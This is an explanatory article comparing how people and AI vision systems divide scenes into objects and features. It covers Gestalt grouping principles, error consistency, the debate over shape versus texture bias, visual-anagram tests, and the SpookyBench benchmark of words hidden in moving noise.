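# How people and AI systems divide the same scene into different objects and features

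## What it means to divide a scene, and how people and machines are compared

Segmentation means dividing an image or video into regions, each of which an observer treats as one thing. People do this all the time and rarely notice it. Some machine-vision systems are trained to outline objects, while others learn to segment implicitly as they learn to name what a picture shows. Psychologists and computer scientists compare people with these systems because both can give the same answer about nearly the same picture but base it on different parts of the picture.

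A photograph shows a grey hairless cat on a kitchen table, partly behind a coffee mug. At 224 by 224, a common input size for vision networks, the image has 50,176 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. None of these 150,528 numbers marks where the cat ends. A fold in the cat's skin may produce a sharper change in brightness than the border between its grey back and a grey wall. The mug splits the visible cat into two patches, which an observer has to join. The observer also has to treat the mug's white body and dark handle as one object, although their colours differ.

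The pixels also don't determine which properties matter. In *AI's vision problem*, Robbins points out that someone packing a mug into a moving box cares about its size and shape and puts it wherever it fits, but the same person filling a cupboard puts it with the other drinkware. A vet may need to identify a cat's ears, eyes and paws separately, while a visitor needs to identify only the cat. So there is no single correct division to judge people and machines against, except relative to a task. *Constituting What Counts*, a philosophical paper, goes further and argues that people and AI systems each build their own picture of what exists in a scene, and that these pictures may not match.

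A feature is a property of the input that a person or a model detects and uses, such as an outline, a texture or a direction of motion. A feature becomes a cue when it serves as evidence for an answer. Fur texture, for example, is a cue for "cat". A hairless cat lacks this cue, and Robbins makes the sweeping claim, in a magazine article, that many vision systems would therefore label it an elephant. Experimenters can measure whether a model tends to rely on texture over shape by testing how often its answers follow shape when the two suggest different answers (its shape bias).

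A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a model produces for an input, written as a list of numbers. If two pictures produce similar lists, they lie close together in the model's representation. Psychologists usually infer a person's representations from judgements, for instance by showing the person three images and asking which two are most alike.

### How people group what they see

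The best-known account of human segmentation comes from Gestalt psychology, a school that Wagemans, Elder and colleagues (2012), in *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception*, trace to a 1912 paper on apparent motion by Max Wertheimer. The Gestalt psychologists proposed that vision organises its input into wholes by a set of grouping principles. The main ones, following Wagemans and colleagues and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, with closure as UC Irvine's *Gestalt Laws* defines it, are these:

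- Proximity: people group elements that lie close together.
- Similarity: people group elements that share a colour, shape or size.
- Common fate: people see parts that move together as one object.
- Good continuation: at a crossing, people see a line carry on smoothly rather than turn sharply.
- Closure: people fill in the missing parts of an outline and see a whole.
- Symmetry: contours that mirror each other tend to look like parts of one thing.
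- Parallelism: so do contours that run side by side.
- Common region: people group elements that lie inside the same enclosing area.
- Connectedness: people group elements that touch or that a line joins.
- Synchrony: people group elements that change at the same moment, even if they change into different states.

Related principles govern which side of a border looks like an object (the figure) and which looks like background. Small, enclosed, convex and symmetric regions tend to become figures. In Rubin's well-known drawing, viewers see a vase when the central region is the figure and two faces in profile when the outer regions are, so the same picture can be segmented in two ways.

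These principles describe tendencies. The Encyclopedia notes that a large majority of observers, though not all, reported seeing the classic displays as the principles predict. The early Gestalt psychologists held that grouping happens before memory has any effect, but later experiments found that familiarity with an object helps determine what people see as figure. If experience shapes human grouping, a network that learns from pictures might acquire some of the same principles, which experiments can test.

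### How a network takes in a picture

A convolutional network processes a picture with kernels, small grids of weights that often cover three by three pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the kernel by the weights and adds the products, which produces a map of where one small pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each later layer applies its own kernels to the previous layer's maps. Units in deeper layers depend on larger areas of the picture, called their receptive fields. A last stage turns the final maps into one score per label. Training adjusts the weights until the correct label tends to score highest, and no part of the procedure requires the network to find an object's border.

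A vision transformer first cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes 196 patches. It converts each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. In every layer, an operation called attention then updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of the lists of all the patches, and the weights depend on what the patches contain. Distant parts of the picture can therefore influence each other from the first layer on, whereas in a convolutional network this usually takes many layers. The patch boundaries don't follow the outlines of objects, so one patch may hold a bit of ear, a bit of mug and some wall.

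A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. In the usual design, an image encoder, often a vision transformer, turns the picture into lists of numbers. A connecting component converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model generates an answer from the converted picture and the text. If such a model miscounts the objects on the table, the written answer alone does not show whether the encoder lost the information or the language model failed to use it.

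These systems usually receive only some of a video's frames. Some networks take short runs of consecutive frames, while vision-language models often receive frames at wide intervals, because every frame adds to the computation. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, and a model that samples one frame a second gets ten of them. Models also differ in their training, since image-trained models learn from separate photographs and video-trained models learn from frames in sequence.

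### Why "the same input" is only roughly the same

A person and a network given the same image file do not take in the same information. Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that human vision is sharp and coloured at the fovea, the centre of the retina, but blurry and nearly colour-blind in the periphery, whereas a digital image may have the same resolution everywhere. People compensate by moving their eyes, so what they take in depends on where they look and for how long. Some of the alterations that change a network's answer are also too small to flip a single bit on an 8-bit colour display, so a person looking at such a display sees the unaltered picture.

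Most networks have no real counterpart to viewing time. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) analysed an experiment in which people saw each 224-by-224-pixel image for 200 milliseconds, too briefly to look around it, and then chose among 16 categories such as car, dog and chair. The networks computed their answers from the complete grid of pixels. They had been trained on 1,000 finer labels, so the experimenters averaged the probabilities within each category, combining all the dog breeds, for example, to get a score for "dog".

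With video, the frame rate adds another mismatch. Wertheimer showed observers two strips of light in different places, one after the other. With about 30 milliseconds between them, the strips seemed to flash together. With about 60, a single strip seemed to move, and above about 200, the observers saw two separate events. These values come from three observers and one display, and they are not universal. Still, a model that receives one frame per second has gaps between frames five times as long as the 200-millisecond gap at which those observers stopped seeing motion.

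People also cannot set aside a lifetime of visual experience when they take part in an experiment. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of a driver scanning the road, who cannot separate the search for pedestrians from everything else he or she knows about them. A pedestrian-detection algorithm has only the skill it acquired in training, though it is not affected by fatigue.

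### Performance, competence and fair tests

A gap between human and machine scores may come from the test rather than from a difference in what they know. Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Firestone draws three rules from earlier experiments for comparing machines with people. Researchers should put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, and, where neither is possible or sensible, fit the task to each.

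Firestone cites Elsayed and colleagues as an example of giving machines human limits. They placed a model of the retina in front of several networks, then searched for changes to a cat picture that would make the networks label it a dog. The changes that worked also looked doglike to people. Zhou and Firestone instead gave people a machine's limits, by showing them odd patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, and having them choose from the labels available to the network. People agreed with the network more often than chance.

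Fitting the task to each observer changed the interpretation of an experiment by Ullman and colleagues. They cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who succeeded fell by 0.71 on average. For vision algorithms on the same crops the drop was only 0.14, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features that the algorithms lack. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, repeated the procedure but let a network select its own crops, and the network's drop was 0.99. People and the network therefore both show a sharp drop, but at different crops. Firestone treats the remaining difference in crops as less significant. It is the more interesting result for the question of what each observer picks out of a scene, because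 it shows that the smallest piece a person can recognise differs from the smallest piece the network can recognise.

A conclusion can still be wrong even when a comparison follows all three rules. Firestone's own example of a deep difference was judging whether two abstract shapes are the same, a task on which nine convolutional networks had performed at or near chance. Funke and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network that had already learned from photographs, on 28,000 images per problem. It reached high accuracy on all 23 problems in the test, including the same-or-different judgements. The earlier failure was due to the smaller networks and their training, not to convolutional networks in general.

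Funke and colleagues offer their own checklist. Experimenters should isolate the property under study, align the conditions, separate a mechanism that suffices for a task from one that is necessary, test whether a result carries over to other stimuli, and resist reading human strategies into a machine. Their experiment on closed outlines shows why the last item is hard. People picked the image with a closed outline 88% of the time, and ResNet-50 classified such images with 99.95% accuracy. But ResNet-50's accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or width, so its high score did not show that it had learned what "closed" means. A second network, BagNet-33, whose receptive field covers only 33 by 33 pixels, reached close to 90%, mostly by detecting the loose end of a short line, which in these images indicated an open outline. ResNet-50 probably did not rely on that cue,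 since it did well on images where BagNet-33 failed. The experiment did not establish what it relied on instead.

Comparisons can also be biased against machines. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against scoring machines by an inflated idea of what people can do.

### Errors, equivalent inputs and representations

Researchers compare observers in three main ways. They record each observer's answers and errors on the same items. They look for inputs that one observer treats as the same and the other does not. Physically different inputs that an observer cannot tell apart are called metamers for that observer. Researchers also compare how each observer's representations are organised, meaning which items lie close together.

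For errors, accuracy is a poor guide. Two observers who each get 80 of 100 pictures right may miss the same 20 or an entirely different 20. Geirhos and colleagues therefore adapted a statistic from the social sciences, Cohen's kappa, and named the result error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often two independent observers with the same accuracies would agree by chance. For two observers who are each 80% accurate, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 80 of the 100 pictures, κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. They then share ten errors, compared with the four expected by chance. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same pictures.

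Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive interpretation of κ. When two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed overlap. In the example, that share is 37.5%. This interpretation no longer holds when accuracies differ, because the difference itself limits how high κ can be. For a person at 95% and a model at 60%, κ cannot exceed about 0.15, even if the model misses every picture that the person misses. κ also ignores which wrong answer each observer gave, so "elephant" and "teapot" for the same picture of a cat count as agreement.

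On images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues found an average κ of 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. Two networks of different design, ResNet-50 and the brain-inspired CORnet-S, reached 0.711 with each other. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) report values between 0.15 and 0.45 for newer models against people, but they used different images, so the two sets of figures do not show a trend. Small differences in κ are also unreliable, because Klein and colleagues calculated that its 95% confidence interval still spans about 0.2 with 400 trials. When they reanalysed a benchmark of 52 models, people still agreed with each other more than any model agreed with people, but each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

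Even a perfect κ would not prove that two observers use the same features. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of quicksort and mergesort, two sorting algorithms that return identical lists by different steps. However, a low κ between observers of similar accuracy is evidence against a shared strategy.

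## Shape against texture in still images

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both the animal's outline and its fur, so the answer "cat" does not reveal which one an observer used. For years, many researchers assumed that convolutional networks rely on shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects, but some results conflicted with this. Networks still named pictures correctly after experimenters had scrambled the overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but leave out its texture, the repeating pattern of its surface. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues; preprint 2018, conference 2019) tested the assumption directly, using pictures in which shape and texture match different answers. Those pictures became the standard test of whether a vision network relies more on shape or texture.

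### A cat with elephant skin

The experimenters made the pictures with style transfer, a technique that uses a trained network to combine the content of one image with the style of another. The content image, here a cat on a white background, sets a target for the network's activity at each place in the picture. The style image, a close-up of elephant skin, sets a target for which small patterns tend to occur together, regardless of where they are. An algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new picture step by step until the picture comes close to both targets. The result has the outline of a cat, with grey, wrinkled skin covering both the body and the background.

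The experimenters started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, covering 16 categories: five kinds of animal, such as bears and elephants, five kinds of vehicle, and six everyday objects, such as bottles, clocks and keyboards. The texture for an animal was usually a patch of skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it was often a picture of many copies of the object, such as a mass of bottles. The experimenters kept only source images that all four networks in the study named correctly, so a network that failed to name the cat in a conflict picture had recognised it in the original photograph. They produced 1,280 conflict pictures.

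Ten people saw all the pictures. On each trial, a picture appeared for 300 milliseconds according to the main text, or 200 according to the appendix, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further visual processing. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said there was no right or wrong answer. The same pictures went to four convolutional networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

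When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For the image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its three most probable labels was a cat.

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether this preference for texture came from the networks' design or their training images. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur keeps its outline, but its surface might have the brushwork of a seascape, so texture no longer helps to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images classified by shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% when trained on the ordinary photographs. The design was the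 same in both cases, so the ordinary photographs must have encouraged the preference for texture.

BagNet-9 resembles BagNet-33 but has a receptive field of only nine by nine pixels. Its top five answers included the correct label for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the stylised pictures. A network can apparently do well on ImageNet using only tiny patches, so training on it does little to make the network learn whole shapes.

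Training on stylised images also made the network more robust to noise, changes of contrast and most other distortions, although it became more sensitive to blur. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to the network's use of shape.

### What the score counts

The percentages above are shape-bias scores:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network is tested on 200 conflict pictures and gives the shape answer for 40, the texture answer for 140 and some other answer for 20. Its shape bias is 40 / (40 + 140), or about 22%. A second network gives 4 shape answers, 14 texture answers and 182 others. Its shape bias is also about 22%, even though it rarely gives either the shape or the texture answer. A third gives 40 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 150 others, so its shape bias is 80%. It gives the shape answer no more often than the first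 network, and its score is higher only because it gives the texture answer less often.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise this and several other objections in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. One of the others is that the usual procedure considers only a short list of labels. If a network's top three answers to a picture are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and the list contains only "cat" and "dog", the procedure records "cat". This restriction makes little difference to an ordinary ResNet-50's preference between shape and texture. The network's shape bias is 22.2% with the short list and either 17.8% or 19.4% with all labels, as the paper's two tables give different figures. But the restriction hides how rarely networks recognise these shapes. Across the convolutional networks the paper tested, average accuracy for shape was 20% with the short list and only 4% with all labels.

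Their more serious objection is that the pictures often make shape easier to recognize than texture. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original conflict pictures. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of κ for groups of people, was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. In some other pictures, the texture hides the shape, such as a keyboard that disappears under elephant skin. Style transfer offers no control over how much evidence each cue supplies. So people in the original experiment may sometimes have chosen shape because they could not tell what the texture was.

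Kim and colleagues built a replacement set in which each picture contains only one cue. For shape, they blurred the inside of an object and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, they cut patches from inside an object and rearranged them, which removed the outline. The shape pictures come from ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, and the texture pictures come from ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberry and cheetah. Agreement among 66 people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Part of that improvement comes from choosing categories that are easy to recognise from the cue being tested. When they tried less distinctive categories, training methods that should increase shape preference no longer produced statistically significant increases, so the study's results may not extend to objects in general.

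The new set uses a different score. A network ranks all its labels for a picture, and the score for that picture is 1 divided by the position of the correct label: 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.01 for hundredth. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score over all shape pictures, and texture sensitivity is calculated the same way. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture. BagNet-9, which uses only tiny patches of a picture, scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as expected.

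ResNet-50 can therefore choose texture about four times out of five when shape and texture conflict, and still use them about equally well when each appears alone. It still differs from people, who identified 99% of the shape pictures correctly and 87% of the texture pictures. The convolutional networks in the study averaged 46% on the shape pictures and 63% on the texture pictures. People chose from a much shorter list of labels, so only the direction of the difference between shape and texture is comparable.

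### Taking one cue away

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the original conclusion. They point out that a "chair texture" made from many chairs also contains pieces of chair outline and chair colours. Texture also fills the background of the conflict pictures, so a network that adds up evidence from every position receives more evidence of texture than of shape. The icons that people clicked on showed object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

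They instead weaken one cue at a time in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy drops. They made four altered versions of each of 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. Cutting the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall shape. Shuffling a six-by-six grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up parts of objects. A filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges reduces texture, and a greyscale version removes colour. Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds, and answered by clicking on written names instead of icons.

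The table gives accuracy on each altered version as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
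| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The second column of figures is the strongest evidence against the idea that networks rely only on texture. Shuffling small pieces of an image leaves the texture inside each piece intact, yet the ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts rather than of the whole object. This could also explain the older result, because elephant skin and masses of bottles contain local contours that such a network would pick up.

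The title still claims more than the numbers support. When texture was reduced, this network lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%, so the network depends on texture considerably more than people do. The filter left roughly half of the texture in place, by the two measures Burgert and colleagues used to check it, and removing all of it might have reduced accuracy further. As a side effect, shuffling adds straight edges that no natural photograph contains. The evidence fits a network that uses local contours most, texture to a lesser degree, and the overall outline less than people do.

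As with the stylised pictures, training makes a large difference. The same ResNet-50 design kept 62% of its accuracy under local shuffling when trained with a modern method that includes more varied alterations of the training pictures. In a separate experiment, networks of this design relied much more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images, where fields and residential areas have few outlines.

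### The same pieces in two arrangements

None of these tests isolates the ability to recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that does. It uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces in different orders. In one pair, for example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

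A diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, made both pictures at once. At each step, the generator predicts how to change the current picture to look more like a wolf. A program then shuffles the 16 pieces into the second order, and the generator predicts how to make that version look more like an elephant. The program puts the second prediction back into the original order, adds it to the first, and updates the picture with the sum. By the end, every piece forms part of both animals. A dark curve might be part of the wolf's back in one picture and the elephant's leg in the other.

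The test has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. An observer gets credit for a pair only by naming both pictures correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 1.2% of the time (1/9 × 1/9). An observer that ignored the order of the pieces would have the same evidence for both pictures, so it would give the same answer twice and score zero. However, new patterns appear at the seams where pieces meet, and an observer could use these to tell the pictures apart. BagNets, which use only small patches and could pick up such patterns, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the seams don't seem to be enough to do well on the test.

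Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while a SigLIP transformer of the same size, trained on pictures paired with text, scored 77.8%. The two transformers were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 76.4% and 75.0%. The best networks came close to the human score. The DINOv2 networks, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, were also near the top, so text is not essential.

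The experimenters also tested a high-scoring DINOv2 network (61.1%) by limiting which patches could share information. The score fell sharply when each patch in the middle layers could draw information only from patches one or two steps away. Letting each patch use only more distant patches changed little. The network apparently needs to relate far-apart regions of the picture, and does so mainly in its middle layers.

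Stylised training raised shape bias considerably but raised the anagram score little or not at all. Kim and colleagues found that training on stylised and ordinary pictures together raised shape sensitivity on their isolated outlines from 0.56 to 0.73. The two findings are compatible if the network became better at recognising clean contours but not at combining distant parts. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and the anagram score was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

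Doshi and colleagues then removed the texture from the background of the original conflict pictures and left it only inside the object, so that the elephant skin ended at the cat's outline. Shape-bias scores rose substantially across the 86 networks, even though the networks had learned nothing new about shape. The increase for ordinary networks was about as large as the increase from stylised training.

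The formula explains part of the rise. With less texture in the picture, a network has less evidence for the texture answer and gives it less often, which raises the ratio even if the number of shape answers stays the same. The plain background probably also makes the outline easier to find, which would increase the number of shape answers. Either way, the result supports Burgert and colleagues' complaint that background texture had skewed the original test.

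### Vision-language models and new words

Many vision-language models use image encoders that learn by matching images with text, such as CLIP and SigLIP. These encoders do well on the newer tests. CLIP came closest to people in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, and SigLIP was among the best on the anagrams. Kim and colleagues tested three encoders from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. All three showed a statistically significant shape preference on the pictures Kim and colleagues made, but only one did on the original conflict pictures.

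These results come from encoders tested without the language model that writes the answers. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, tested complete systems with a task adapted from research on children. Psychologists teach a child a made-up name for an object, such as "dax", and see which other objects the child calls by that name. Children tend to accept a change of colour or texture more readily than a change of shape. Psychologists call this a shape bias too, but it concerns how a person extends a new word, while the score for conflict pictures measures which of two known labels an observer picks.

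Tür and colleagues generated pictures of 90 objects. Thirty were familiar, 30 combined familiar things, such as a boar merged with a toaster, and 30 resembled nothing that exists. They gave each object a made-up name, calling a chair a "blomwich", for example. An image generator or a simple editing program then altered each object in up to 20 steps, which included removing parts, adding parts, deforming its shape or replacing its surface. Thirty people saw an original beside an altered version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether both could have the same name. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models did the same.

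People and models largely agreed on which changes matter. Adding or removing parts lowered the ratings most, followed by deforming the shape. New colours and textures had much less effect. GPT-4o mini came closest to the human ratings, with rank correlations of about 0.9.

People were less willing than most models to keep applying a name to an object as it changed. After ten rounds of removing parts or deforming the shape, the average human rating was below 3, which means that people somewhat disagreed that the name still applied. Most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. People eventually rated unfamiliar objects two points lower than familiar ones, whereas the models rated both about the same.

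Some of these high ratings may have little to do with vision. In a follow-up, Tür and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL, one of the open models, 1,000 pairs of entirely different objects, and it gave about 30% of them a 6. A tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests would produce such ratings even if the encoder had captured every difference between the objects. The experimenters also checked 100 of the pictures by hand and found 18 noisy or otherwise unsuitable. The two commercial models are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, which may give lower ratings.

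### Preference and ability

Researchers still use the original conflict pictures. For example, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) include them in an evaluation in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* and list texture bias among the current weaknesses of vision networks. The pictures show which answer a system tends to give when these particular shapes and textures conflict, which is useful to know if real pictures will contain similar conflicts, such as an animal in camouflage or a toy with a printed surface.

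The shape bias score is a poor guide to which features a system has. Kim and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. One of them had a shape bias of 74% on the original pictures, compared with 22% for the ordinary network, which made it far more humanlike by that measure. But it recognised shapes less well when shown isolated outlines, with a shape sensitivity of 0.43 compared with the ordinary network's 0.56. Its texture sensitivity was also lower, at 0.50 compared with 0.57.

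People show the same gap between preference and ability with the cues reversed. In the original experiment, they almost always answered with the shape (a shape bias of 95.9%). When Kim and colleagues asked people to name the texture in the same pictures, they succeeded 42% of the time, and with clean patches of texture they reached 87%. A strong shape bias therefore doesn't mean that people can't recognise textures.

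## Shapes that can be seen only in motion

A still picture of a cat with elephant skin contains both the outline and the texture, even if an observer uses only one of them. In a video, however, motion can reveal an object that isn't visible in any single frame. A camouflaged moth comes close to this. It is hard to find on bark while it sits still and easy to find once it crawls, because its markings move together while the bark stays still. Gestalt psychologists call this grouping by shared motion the principle of common fate.

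People can group by common fate without knowing the object or its surface. *Object segmentation from common fate* (Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge, 2024) cites two demonstrations. In 1973, Gunnar Johansson showed that viewers recognise the movement of living things from a few moving dots. Much later, Robert and colleagues turned videos of animals and objects into random dots that kept the original motion. Individual frames gave no useful hint of the content, but people could still tell what kind of animal or object was moving in the videos.

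### How noise can hide a word

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, used common fate to test vision-language models. Their benchmark, SpookyBench, consists of black-and-white videos in which every frame looks like the static on an old television. They hide a word in four steps:

1. They draw the word as a mask, which marks each pixel as inside or outside the letters.
2. They generate two separate sheets of random black and white grains.
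3. They fill the inside of the letters from one sheet and the outside from the other.
4. From frame to frame, they slide the two sheets in opposite directions and leave the mask where it is.

The letters work like holes cut in a screen: noise streams past behind them, but the holes stay put.

Suppose each grain is one pixel and half the pixels are black, at random. In any one frame, a pixel is black with probability 1/2 whether it is inside or outside a letter. Every possible frame is equally likely whatever the word is, so no person or machine can do better than chance at identifying the word from one frame.

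Two frames are enough to reveal the word. The table follows eight pixels in one column inside a letter, with 1 for black and 0 for white. The noise there moves up one row per frame.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 | Row 6 | Row 7 | Row 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Frame 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Rows 3 to 6 of the first frame contain 0, 1, 0, 1. The same values appear one row higher in the second frame, in rows 2 to 5, as they would if the noise had moved up. If it had moved down, they would appear in rows 4 to 7, which contain 0, 1, 1, 0 instead.

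Each pixel in a patch has a 1/2 chance of fitting the wrong direction by accident, so a whole patch of n pixels has a 2^-n chance. That is 1 in 16 for four pixels, but about 1 in 33.5 million for 25. A SpookyBench frame has only 518,400 pixels, so a program that compares 25-pixel patches would make almost no false matches. It could mark where the noise moves up and where it moves down, and the border between the two regions would outline the word.

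In the actual videos, a single frame may contain a faint trace of the shape. The grains measure one to three pixels across, and an outline can cut through a larger grain and leave an odd sliver. The share of white grains varies from 10% to 90%. For scenes with moving objects, Upadhyay and colleagues use a variant in which the noise moves inside the object and stands still elsewhere. They take the objects' changing outlines from real footage.

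### Results for people and models

SpookyBench has 451 videos: 210 of words or phrases, 184 of single objects and 57 of moving scenes. The videos last about seven seconds on average. Six people watched all of them and typed what they saw. They correctly identified 98.9% of the words, 98.2% of the objects and 94.3% of the scenes, or 98.0% overall.

All 29 vision-language models in the results table, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%. Upadhyay and colleagues told the models that the content was visible only in changes over time, and in a longer version of the instructions told them to look for regions that move in opposite directions. The researchers accepted several answers for each object and scene, and also had GPT-4o check for responses that came close in meaning, but there were none. The Qwen models kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup", and other models described cats and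 buildings that weren't there.

Upadhyay and colleagues then showed three people 120 of the videos at five frame rates. The viewers' accuracy was 95.6% at 30 frames a second, 95.0% at 20, 59.4% at 10, 12.8% at 5 and 0% at 1. GPT-4o and three versions of Qwen scored 0% at every rate. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that frame rate can't explain the difference in accuracy between people and models.

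In another experiment, the researchers did the motion analysis for the models. They used a classical algorithm, with no neural network, to calculate the optical flow, an estimate of where each pixel moves between two frames. They then drew lines on the noisy frames wherever the direction of motion changed. With these lines, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 51.5% and GPT-4o scored 59.1%. On single objects alone, GPT-4o reached 83.3%. Both models could therefore name many of the shapes once another program had segmented the frames. On moving scenes, both models stayed below 4%, because a body with several moving parts produces broken lines that are hard to interpret.

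### Architecture, training or missing frames

The project's page, *SpookyBench* (2026), calls the result a "robust, architecture-level failure of every modern Video-VLM", meaning that the models' design gives them no way to detect motion across frames, so more data or better prompts won't help. The experiments don't rule out less drastic explanations.

The models may never have received the signal, because they may sample only some of the frames. A model that takes 32 frames from a seven-second clip gets about 4.5 frames a second, and people scored only 12.8% at five frames a second. Raising the file's frame rate makes no difference if the system then discards most of the frames.

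Suppose a letter is 100 pixels tall and the noise moves four pixels per frame, at 30 frames a second. In the next frame, 96 of the 100 rows of noise inside the letter are still there, four rows further along. After a second, the noise has moved 120 pixels and all of it has left the letter. A program could still recover part of the outline from the background, where some of the old noise remains, by testing very large shifts. People evidently can't do this, since they scored 0% at one frame a second.

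Missing frames could also explain why the drawn lines helped so much. Flow algorithms normally compare neighbouring frames, so a line on a single frame would carry information from frames that the model may have skipped.

Sampling is less likely to explain the failures in a second experiment, in which Upadhyay and colleagues trained two vision encoders on 64-frame clips. The encoders only had to detect whether a video contained a hidden shape, and half of the 1,000 videos did. Accuracy stayed close to 50% for both, which is chance. DINOv3 processes each frame separately and averages the results, so it was bound to fail if single frames contain no information about the shape. V-JEPA 2 learned from video and combines information across frames, so its failure is better evidence of a real limitation.

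However, V-JEPA 2 also reached only 52% to 56% on the videos it was trained on. A large network can often memorise a few hundred examples from accidental details, such as the exact grains in one frame, without detecting any motion. V-JEPA 2 failed to do even this, so the training procedure may have been unsuitable. The experimenters also supplied the clips at 256 by 256 pixels. If they shrank the whole frame to that size, each new pixel would have averaged about eight old ones, while the grains were one to three pixels across. The blurred noise would still have moved, but with much lower contrast.

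Experiments that fine-tuned complete vision-language models have a similar weakness. Upadhyay and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 400 SpookyBench videos for up to 30 passes, and both still scored 0% on test videos. Training on 1,100 videos gave the same result, so the models probably needed more than familiarity with the format. But 1,100 videos is very little for learning a new visual ability, particularly when the only feedback is the correct word. The models might do better if they first learned an easier task, such as telling which way a full sheet of noise moves.

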